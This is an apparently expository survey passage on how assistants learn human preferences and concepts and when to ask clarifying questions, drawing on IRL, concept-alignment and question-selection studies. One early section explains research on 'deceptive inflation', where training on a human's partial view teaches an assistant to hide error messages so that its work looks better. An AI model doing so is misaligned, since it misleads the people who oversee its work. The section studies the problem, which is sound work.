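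People depart from the standard models in some well-documented ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews earlier work on these, including risk sensitivity and hyperbolic discounting, in which people put extra weight on the immediate present. It also cites a finding that inference can fail catastrophically when the assistant is wrong about which options a person had. If the principal starts with meat because she has not noticed the tomatoes, an assistant that thinks she saw them will lean towards inferring that she wants the sandwich when she wants soup. Learning people's biases from data along with their rewards has proved difficult in practice.

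### Principals who see only part of what happened

A person who judges an assistant's finished work may not see everything that happened, unlike the players in an assistance game. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The person compares its attempts by reading the logs. If she treats a log without errors as a good sign, training on her judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors.

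Training that ignores a human evaluator's limited view can provably fail in two ways. Suppose each course of events always produces the same observations. If the resulting policy is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy would have looked best to her, the assistant must be doing at least one of two things. It may make her overestimate its work more than an optimal assistant would, which is called deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real reward to stop her from underestimating its work, which is called overjustification. For example, an overjustifying assistant might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation succeeded.

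A designer could try to fix this by modelling what the human sees and believes. Lang and colleagues describe her beliefs with a matrix B, which gives the probability she assigns to each course of events after each observation. Even if the assistant knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons, some ambiguity can remain. Let G be the total reward for each course of events. The comparisons determine G up to a constant and up to any change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. Lang and colleagues write this set of changes as ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into totals.

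Suppose a successful installation looks the same to the principal whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and she thinks both cases are equally likely. If her comparisons show that such a result is worth 5 on average, each version may be worth 5, or the honest version may be worth 0 and the suppressed one 10. The data fit both possibilities equally well. An assistant that settled on the second would hide errors even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

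In the example with the detailed log, no such ambiguity remains, so the comparisons identify G up to a constant. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in B cause only small errors in G in this situation. They also ran four simulated cases with an artificial principal. Training that accounted for the principal's limited view found the best policy in three cases, while ordinary training found it in none. In one of those three, the theory predicted remaining ambiguity, so they attributed that success to luck.

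Two-way questioning could help here, because the principal could ask the assistant what happened before she judges it. She would need reliable answers about things she cannot see, and Lang and colleagues described getting such answers as an unsolved problem.

### Conditions a designer can check

- Find two very different reward functions that fit the data equally well, and compute the best policy for each in every environment where the assistant will work. If the policies differ in a way that matters, the assistant needs more evidence.
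- If the states are few enough to list, compute Rolland and colleagues' rank condition for the environments in the data. When the transition probabilities are estimates, also check that small changes to them do not greatly change the answer, because the rank itself is very sensitive to such errors.
- List everything that the principal could not influence but the assistant can. Her past behaviour may contain no information about how she values these things, so the assistant has to ask.
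- Choose two reference outcomes to fix the scale, and compare them again in each setting where the principal makes choices. If she picks the better one less reliably in some settings, use a separate β for each.
- Write down which options the principal knew about, how far ahead she was planning and how she treats risk. Repeat the inference with other plausible assumptions and see whether the assistant's decisions change.
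- State the normative assumption that separates her values from her mistakes, such as sincerity in answering simple questions, and ask her to confirm some of the conclusions that depend on it.
- List outcomes that look the same to the principal but could differ in value. Show her the difference before she judges them, or keep the assistant from choosing between them on its own.

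## Agreeing on what concepts mean

Suppose the principal asks the assistant to clean the table, and the assistant asks how much a clean table matters to her. She truthfully answers that it matters a lot. By "clean" she means free of crumbs, but the assistant takes it to mean free of objects, so it puts away the book she had left open at her page. More truthful answers to the same kind of question would only have made the assistant more confident in its misreading.

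The identification results above do not cover this error, because they assume that both agents describe the world with the same states and features. A *feature* is a property that a reward function takes into account, such as the number of crumbs on a table or a cup's distance from a laptop. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to share such concepts before they can share values, and call this *concept alignment*. In one of their examples, a young child sees someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a wide one, and believes the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want to divide juice fairly and still disagree about who got more.

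### How often people mean different things

Even common nouns mean different things to different people, as Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They asked 1,799 people about either animals or US politicians. Each participant compared one target word with 36 pairs of alternatives, saying, for instance, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants saw every pair twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, but two participants chosen at random agreed only about half the time. Using a clustering method that allowed for inconsistent answers, the researchers found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

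These comparisons are an indirect measure, since two people can disagree about what a finch resembles and still point to the same bird. Participants also expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. This is more worrying for an assistant, because people this confident that others share their concepts will rarely think to explain them, and the assistant will often have to ask what they mean.

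### Separating concepts from values

In *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, a short forum note, Alex Ray divides the sharing of values into two parts. *Ontology transmission* conveys which things and concepts an agent distinguishes, and *value assignment* conveys how much each matters to that agent. In the table example, ontology transmission conveys that crumbs and objects are different things and that "clean" refers to crumbs. Value assignment conveys how much the principal minds crumbs compared with, say, the noise of a vacuum cleaner.

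If the assistant's only error is in its value assignment, it gives a feature the wrong weight, and further comparisons can correct that weight. If its ontology is wrong, it attributes the person's answers to the wrong feature. If its ontology lacks the feature altogether, it has no weight for that feature that comparisons could correct.

One reply to Ray's note objects that sharing values is not always a sensible first step, because the other agent could misreport its own values in return to get a better deal. This objection applies to agents with conflicting interests, but in an assistance game both players want the same reward, so neither can gain by misreporting.

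### Inferring the concept and the value together

A person's behaviour usually gives evidence about their ontology and their values at the same time, rather than first one and then the other. Suppose the assistant watches the principal wipe around a book without moving it. By "clean" she may mean free of crumbs or free of objects, and she may care much or little about cleanliness. The assistant initially considers all four combinations equally likely. The table gives illustrative probabilities that she would wipe around the book in each case.

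| What "clean" means to her | Cares much | Cares little |
|---|---|---|
| Free of crumbs | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Free of objects | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Someone who cared a lot about a clear surface would probably have moved the book. So an assistant that is certain "clean" means free of objects puts the probability that she cares a lot at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3), or 14%. If it considers both meanings, the probability is (0.9 + 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3), or 70%. The same calculation gives a 74% probability that she uses "clean" to mean free of crumbs.

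More evidence makes the first assistant's error worse. If she wipes around the book again the next day, the first assistant lowers its probability that she cares a lot to 3%, while the assistant that considers both meanings raises its probability to 89%. These figures assume that the two days are independent given what she means and how much she cares.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, apply the same idea to the way a person understands a situation. People often plan with a simplified picture of a task, called a *construal*, which leaves out details they have not noticed or do not understand. The observer infers the construal along with the reward function R:

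P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the observed trajectory and T̃ is the transition function the person has in mind. Standard IRL instead uses the true transition function T, which assumes the person knows exactly what every action will do.

Like the principal who had not noticed the tomatoes, Alice in their example is unaware of one of her options. She would rather get her coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant, but she goes to the restaurant because she doesn't know she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building.

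Rane and her co-authors modeled this with three mazes. Blue blocks stand for buildings, and some have light-blue notches that a walker can pass through. The simulated walker prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but treats every block as solid. In two of the mazes, the pink goal can be reached only through a notch, so the walker goes to the yellow goal in those two and the pink goal in the third. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. A model that also inferred how the walker construed the maze found the correct preference, pink.

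The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% of them correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in the three easier cases 98% or 99% were right. The participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with standard IRL, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had also told participants that some walkers might not pay attention to the notches. This gave them the same advantage as the joint model, which had the two possible construals built into it. Outside a maze, an assistant would first have to realise that a person might have overlooked something.

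The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The last factor measures how far the person's beliefs about an action's results are from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 90|R|max per unit of mismatch, where |R|max is the largest absolute reward. But the values of any two policies differ by at most 20|R|max at that γ, so the limit is informative only when the mismatch is below about 0.22. Mistaking an open notch for a wall is a mismatch of 2, so the maze simulation is better evidence than the theorem for errors of that kind.

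### Noticing an ambiguity

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists detecting such cases as an open problem called *inductive ambiguity identification*. It illustrates the problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A better system would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asked how to classify one.

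One approach they discussed is "knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK. The learner keeps every plausible hypothesis and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it reports that the case is ambiguous, and a person supplies the answer. If its hypotheses were "tank type" and "brightness", it would ask about the first bright picture of an American tank, because the two would disagree. Under certain conditions, such a learner asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. However, efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the set had to include a correct one.

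That last condition is hard to meet with everyday concepts. Suppose the assistant considers only the crumb and object meanings of "clean", and someone leaves a coffee ring on an otherwise empty table. The table counts as clean under both meanings, so the assistant has no reason to ask.

Demonstrations raise a related problem when the assistant has the right feature on its list but cannot tell whether it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

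exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is its weight in the reward function, and βᵢ is how reliably she attended to it. When βᵢ is close to zero, any value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which an agent either pursues the feature or ignores it. It also uses a language model to estimate which features are relevant to the task, which helps avoid pointless questions. The robot then says in a plain sentence which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

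### Teaching a missing feature

If the feature is not on the list at all, the assistant needs some sign that it is missing. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, look for this sign in people's corrections. When a person pushes the robot's arm away from its planned path, the robot estimates β, which normally measures how reliably she chooses. The estimate is low if no weighting of the known features makes the push look sensible. The robot takes this as a sign that a feature is missing and asks her to teach it. A clumsy push could also lower the estimate, so the robot may ask for a new feature when none is missing.

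She teaches the feature by guiding the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. Bobu and her co-authors call such a movement a *feature trace*. The feature should decrease along the trace, so the robot can infer which of any two positions on it has the higher value. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in their experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons, adds the new feature to its list, and then uses the original push to work out how much the feature matters.

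With ten traces, this method recovered the true reward function more accurately than a neural network trained on ten full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data points. A demonstration has to show both what matters and how to weigh it against other things, while a trace only has to show the feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer follow-up, also lets people teach features one at a time before reward learning begins.

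Twelve people who had not used the method before then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but much better than random ones, and the resulting reward functions still beat those learned from expert demonstrations. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. Recognising for oneself which features the robot lacks is harder, and some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm.

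### Resolving ambiguity with language models

A language model can often suggest what a vague instruction refers to. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use one to interpret an instruction and a demonstration together. A person shows a robot how to deliver a mug and says only "Stay away", which could refer to the table, the laptop or a human nearby. The language model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

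A language model also uses the completed instruction to work out which parts of the robot's surroundings are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when an irrelevant part changes. With clear instructions, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that used language without such a penalty. With ambiguous instructions, the model suggested 1.12 readings on average, usually just one, and the correct reading was among them 76.4% of the time. The test used only six simple preferences, each about distance from a single object.

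Asking would catch some of these errors, but language models often answer an ambiguous request without asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. It trains models by rewarding a clarifying question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A model that always asked would never miss an ambiguity, so *CLEAT* (2026) measures more than how often its trained model asks. The model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and complete instructions together. Other methods that asked about as often were much less accurate at judging when a question was needed.

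### When to clarify and when to wait

A clarification is worth its cost if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong in a way that matters, L is the resulting loss, and c is the cost of raising the question. After watching the principal wipe around the book once, the assistant gives a 26% probability to the object meaning. Suppose leaving the book in place costs 1 if she wanted the table clear, and putting it away costs 3 if she did not. Leaving it is the better guess, with an expected loss of 0.26 × 1 = 0.26. If a question would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when the question costs less than 0.26.

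Asking a question is less worthwhile if she can easily correct the mistake. If the time and trouble of asking for the book to be moved afterwards amount to a loss of only 0.1, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.026, and even a question with a loss of 0.05 is not worth asking. But if the assistant is about to throw away a pile of papers, a correction would come too late.

People follow a similar rule to some extent. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the bar had many drinks, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure whether it was a cocktail or a soft drink. When it had only a few, they tended to list them all, which works whatever the customer wants. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to ask when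 a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though this effect was small. Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and adding a third made no detectable difference.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model lists what the user might mean, and the assistant weights each possibility. It then simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct an immediate attempt, and chooses the option with the higher expected reward after costs. In a test on ambiguous questions, simulated users either had to accept the first answer or could correct it. When they could correct it, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections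 in total, while every other method needed more.

In a household cooking test, REVOIR saw examples from some users and then satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Assistants that relied on general reasoning asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason, and did not become consistently more accurate. The users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question or correction ahead.

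Waiting to ask is also a problem when work built on the wrong meaning is hard to undo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for computer tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. For one set of tool-use tasks, the table shows the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the missing information arrived | What to produce | Which data to use |
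|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A misunderstanding about the goal affects almost every later step, so clarifying the goal only helps early on. An agent can partly work out for itself which data to use, so clarifying that loses its value more slowly. Each figure is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the small differences are unreliable, but the early drop in the goal column is large. In a separate set of office tasks, where the models decided for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

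The cost c also depends on who else needs the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human. If an agent searches for the missing information itself, the human is free to help with the other tasks.

An agent can sometimes explain part of what it means at the start and add more later. Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Sharing the Cost of Success*, designed a game in which a guide tells a follower which puzzle piece to pick up. Describing the piece takes the guide 3 points of effort, giving a direction takes 2, confirming or rejecting a move takes 1, and silence takes none. Giving four directions (up, up, right, take) would therefore use 8 points. A description followed by one confirmation uses 4, and the guide can still step in if the follower heads for the wrong piece.

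### Why nobody can settle every concept beforehand

Bobu and her co-authors think designers cannot list in advance every feature that users might care about. Rane and her co-authors retell a more general argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word may mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and nothing the speaker does will rule out all the alternatives. Rane and her co-authors conclude that concept alignment has to continue throughout an interaction, just as people keep adjusting their understanding of each other as they talk.

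In practice, an assistant needs to settle only the differences in meaning that would change what it should do. If someone tells it to keep the gavagai out of the vegetable garden, it can succeed under any of Quine's translations, because keeping out a rabbit also keeps out its undetached parts. *Avoiding Conflict* likewise argues that speakers can sometimes coordinate without agreeing on their concepts.

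A harmless difference in how two agents understand a concept can become important when the task changes. The US Supreme Court once ruled that a tomato was a vegetable, not a fruit, for tax purposes. A principal and an assistant who disagree about this can make tomato soup together for years and discover the disagreement only when the principal asks for a fruit salad.

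## Choosing which questions to ask

Even after the two agents agree on what their words mean, the assistant could ask far more questions than anyone would answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

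### The questioning loop

Most methods for choosing questions go through the same steps over and over. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, set them out for a language model that has received an ambiguous request:

1. Write a varied sample of solutions that fit everything the user has said so far. The sample represents the assistant's belief.
2. Write several candidate questions.
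3. For each question, work out what the user would answer if each solution were the one she wanted.
4. Score each question by how well the answers separate the solutions, minus the cost of asking.
5. Ask the question with the highest score.
6. Add the answer to the request, and return to the first step.

In a ten-round version of 20 Questions, a language model had to guess an animal. Each round, it listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, wrote five possible questions, and asked the one that split the list most evenly. The model found the right animal sooner this way than when it chose questions without calculating the splits, although the difference was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The method did worse when it weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely, because those probabilities favoured some animals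 for no good reason.

### Kinds of query

Information is measured in bits. The assistant learns one bit from a yes-or-no answer when it considers both answers equally likely, and a question with n possible answers can yield at most log₂ n bits. The main kinds of query differ in how much they can reveal and in what the principal must do to answer them.

| Query | What the response can reveal | Cost or weakness |
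|---|---|---|
| Comparison ("this route or that one?") | Which of two options she prefers, at most one bit | Quick to answer, but the assistant needs many |
| Yes-or-no question ("do you like spicy food?") | A general preference, at most one bit | Quick to answer, but her real answer may be "it depends" |
| Hypothetical case ("would you accept this one?") | Her judgement of a case that may never have occurred to her | Quick to answer, but covers only that case |
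| Demonstration ("show me how you carry the cup") | Many choices at once, including how she trades one thing off against another | Takes time and skill, and the assistant has to separate her values from her limitations |
| Correction ("stop me if this is wrong") | That the present plan is wrong, and often in which direction | The assistant has to start making the mistake first |
| Open question ("what matters to you here?") | Anything she can put into words, including features the assistant lacks | Takes more thought to answer and more work to interpret |

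Queries do not have to use words, and agents that train together can develop wordless ones of their own.

In a second test, Kobalczyk and colleagues had language models write programs from incomplete descriptions, with up to four queries each. Some queries proposed a test case for the user to confirm or reject. Others gave an input and asked what the program should output. These output queries have many possible answers and could be more informative, but a human user would have to work out the output. In the experiment, a correct program supplied the answers, so no person had to.

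*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of question on 388 people. GPT-4 interviewed participants for up to five minutes about which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked each person yes-or-no questions, open questions or questions about invented cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases.

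The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the researchers also considered how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, though the bread study was too small to establish a difference. Participants found yes-or-no questions and invented cases less demanding than writing a paragraph. So a question that could in principle reveal more may reveal less in five minutes if people find it hard to answer.

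In the email task, people's stated preferences also sometimes differed from their choices. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person, though this may have been chance. Only the questions about invented cases gave a statistically significant improvement. An assistant can use such cases to check a general rule against the principal's judgement, and ask her which to follow if they conflict. A designer can also hold back some cases to test the finished reward function.

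The format of a question can also bias the answer. If the assistant asks a tea drinker whether she would like espresso or filter coffee, she may politely pick one, and an assistant that takes her answer at face value will rule out tea. Offering "neither" and "not sure" avoids this if the assistant can interpret those answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" as random noise and leave it out of their model. Questions might also change what people want, as opposed to recording it badly. Li and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much like those who had only written a paragraph.

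### Information gain and the value of information

There are two standard ways to score a question. *Expected information gain* measures how much the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about θ. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the belief b:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

If b′ is the belief after the answer to question q, then

EIG(q) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

where E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. If the principal never makes a mistake, this equals the entropy of the answer itself. With 20 equally likely animals, a question that splits them 10 to 10 yields 1 bit and one that splits them 5 to 15 yields 0.81 bits, so even splits are best.

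*Value of information* measures how much the answer should improve the assistant's decision. If R̄(a; b) is the expected reward of action a under belief b, then

VoI(q) = E[maxₐ R̄(a; b′)] − maxₐ R̄(a; b)

The first term is the expected reward of choosing after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected reward of choosing now. Some researchers, including Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, use the name for only the first term, so their figures are not directly comparable with gains.

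The two scores can rank questions differently. Suppose the assistant is shopping and has room for either a bag of coffee beans or a box of tea. The principal may want espresso (A, with probability 0.5), filter coffee (B, 0.3) or tea (C, 0.2). The beans are worth 1 to her under A or B, the tea is worth 1 under C, and each is worth 0 otherwise. Without asking a question, the assistant should buy the beans, for an expected reward of 0.8.

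| Question | Expected information gain | Expected reward after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it espresso? | 1 bit | 0.8 | 0 |
| Is it filter coffee? | 0.88 bits | 0.8 | 0 |
| Is it tea? | 0.72 bits | 1 | 0.2 |

If the assistant asks about espresso and she says yes, it buys beans. If she says no, the probabilities become 0.6 for filter coffee and 0.4 for tea, so it still buys beans. The assistant gains a full bit of information about her tastes, but the answer doesn't affect what it buys. It would learn less by asking about tea, but a "yes" would lead it to buy tea instead of beans.

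Many systems nevertheless choose questions by information gain, including the method of Kobalczyk and colleagues and *CLAIM* (2026). In *CLAIM*, several language models answer a user's query before and after a simulated clarification. The system groups their answers by meaning and selects the clarifying question that most reduces the entropy across the groups.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, their question-asking assistant, with two variants, one that scored questions by information gain and one that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, both variants were about as accurate as the original on ambiguous questions that the assistant had only one chance to answer, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions of their own.

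Information gain has an advantage when many more questions will follow. In the animal game, suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct guess. "Is it a mammal?" might split the 20 animals evenly, while "Is it an aardvark?" separates one from the other 19. If the assistant has to guess after the next answer, both questions raise its chance of being right from 5% to 10%, so they have the same value of information. But if it can ask four more questions, the even split is much better. Calculating the value of information only one question ahead doesn't account for this. Calculating further ahead would, but the number of possible conversations soon becomes too large to check.

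### When to stop

The assistant should ask the question with the highest VoI(q) − c(q), where c(q) is the penalty for asking and answering it, and act once no question has a positive net value. The rule p × L > c from the previous section is the special case in which one answer would settle the matter. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies the same trade-off in tasks such as planning a holiday with a language model. Only the traveller knows her own tastes, while the model has information about the available options, which she lacks, and about how tastes vary between people.

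In the shopping example, asking about tea is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2. Suppose the principal says she does not want tea. The assistant is still unsure whether she wants espresso or filter coffee (0.95 bits of uncertainty), but it should stop asking because it will buy beans either way. An assistant required to reduce its uncertainty below half a bit would ask again for no benefit.

Looking only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, can also make an assistant stop asking too soon. Suppose it can ask about espresso and about filter coffee, but not about tea, and each question carries a penalty of 0.05. Neither question has any value alone, so an assistant using a one-step rule would buy beans immediately. But if it asks about espresso first, and about filter coffee only if she says no, it will always know what to buy. This raises the expected reward by 0.2, for an average penalty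 of 0.075.

The penalty for asking a question should reflect the effort it takes. In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a word budget for each message. Messages within the budget had no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rose linearly with length, reaching 1 at twice the budget. In their cooking test, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of users' preferences without any examples from earlier users. It nearly matched an assistant that always asked, while asking about one eleventh as many questions.

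Inconsistent answers make questions less valuable. If the principal answers "is it tea?" wrongly 10% of the time, the expected reward after her answer is 0.9, and the value of asking falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If she is wrong 20% of the time, a "yes" leaves coffee and tea equally likely, and the question has no value, though it still yields 0.18 bits of information. Asking twice would help if her errors were independent. The assistant would then buy tea only after two yeses, for an expected reward of about 0.9. But a principal who misheard the question will probably repeat her wrong answer, and a tired one may make more errors each time she is asked.

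If the assistant correctly models how the person answers, and can ask without penalty, asking cannot lower its expected reward, because it can always ignore the answer. Asking can lower the expected reward of an assistant that assumes she is always right. If she is wrong 30% of the time, that assistant would still follow every answer, and its expected reward would be only 0.7, less than if it had not asked.

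### Questions that people find easy to answer

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotics program that generated pairs of short driving trajectories and asked people which they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. The program chose each pair so that either answer would count against as many of the remaining weightings as possible. Because people make mistakes, an answer made those weightings less probable but didn't eliminate them.

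This approach, called *active preference learning*, needed fewer comparisons than choosing pairs at random. However, *Asking Easy Questions* (Biyik, Palan and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that its scoring rule could give the highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. Under the model of noisy choice, each answer then has a 50% chance whatever the weights are, so the rule scores the question as if the answer would halve the possibilities. But the person has no basis for choosing, so the answer reveals nothing about the weights.

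Biyik and his co-authors used information gain instead. It can also be written as

EIG(q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

where the first term is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer and the second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the assistant knew θ. For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The best questions are ones where the assistant cannot predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

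Suppose the assistant considers two reward functions equally likely, and they disagree about which of two routes is better. If the routes differ in reward by 4 under each function and β = 1, the person will choose the better one 98% of the time under the logistic rule, and the comparison yields 0.87 bits. If the gap is only 0.5, she will choose it 62% of the time, and the comparison yields 0.04 bits. The assistant would need about twenty comparisons with the smaller gap to learn as much as from one with the larger gap.

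### Training language models to ask

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions but did not train it to do so. Later researchers trained models to ask better questions, usually by simulating the user.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used three language models. A *questioner* received a task, such as suggesting a pasta recipe. A *roleplayer* had a written persona and answered the questions in character. An *oracle* saw both the task and the persona and wrote an ideal answer. For each of 25,500 pairings of a task with a persona, the questioner held ten conversations of up to three questions each. The researchers kept the conversation that made the oracle's answer most probable according to the original model, then trained the questioner on it. After two rounds of training, the questioner's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

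Training the model on questions alone made it worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own answers. When they used the oracle's answers instead, the model learned to make things up, presumably because those answers contained details about the persona that had not come up in the conversation.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the consequences of everything it said, including its questions. For each possible response, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation and scored the result. The score rewarded success at the task and engagement, as judged by a language model, and penalised length. Performance on three kinds of simulated task rose by a relative 18.5% on average over the best untrained baseline, which was told to ask for clarification. Some of the absolute gains were small. For example, accuracy on difficult mathematics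 problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4%.

M R and colleagues came closest to training on the value of information directly. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a natural request. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. It then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered. The gains from successive questions add up to the total gain over the conversation, so rewarding the final description also rewards questions that only help later.

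The trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing details, compared with 27.7% for the original. Without asking questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions and not its guesses. However, the reward counted all missing details equally. In the furniture catalogue, a model trained this way would get as much credit for learning about the food as about the table. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but a language model had assigned the weights without information about what the pictures were for.

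In one study, 76 people each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop. The figures are averages per picture.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the whole dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

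People answered fewer questions with the trained model and got closer to the photograph, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. Counting only the questions would overstate how much effort they saved. Participants could also check the photograph at any time, whereas people who are still working out what they want rarely have a fixed target to check.

The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop. When simulated users let it choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it had to ask one question per missing detail. Its training had always fixed the number of questions, so it was never trained to decide when to stop. M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn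 to ask the most valuable questions first. But with impatient users it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

All three projects trained their models with simulated users, who never get bored and whose preferences are consistent and written down in advance. The two studies with people show that the skill carries over to real users to some extent, but not whether the questions would help someone whose preferences are vague or contradictory.

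### A guarantee on the number of queries

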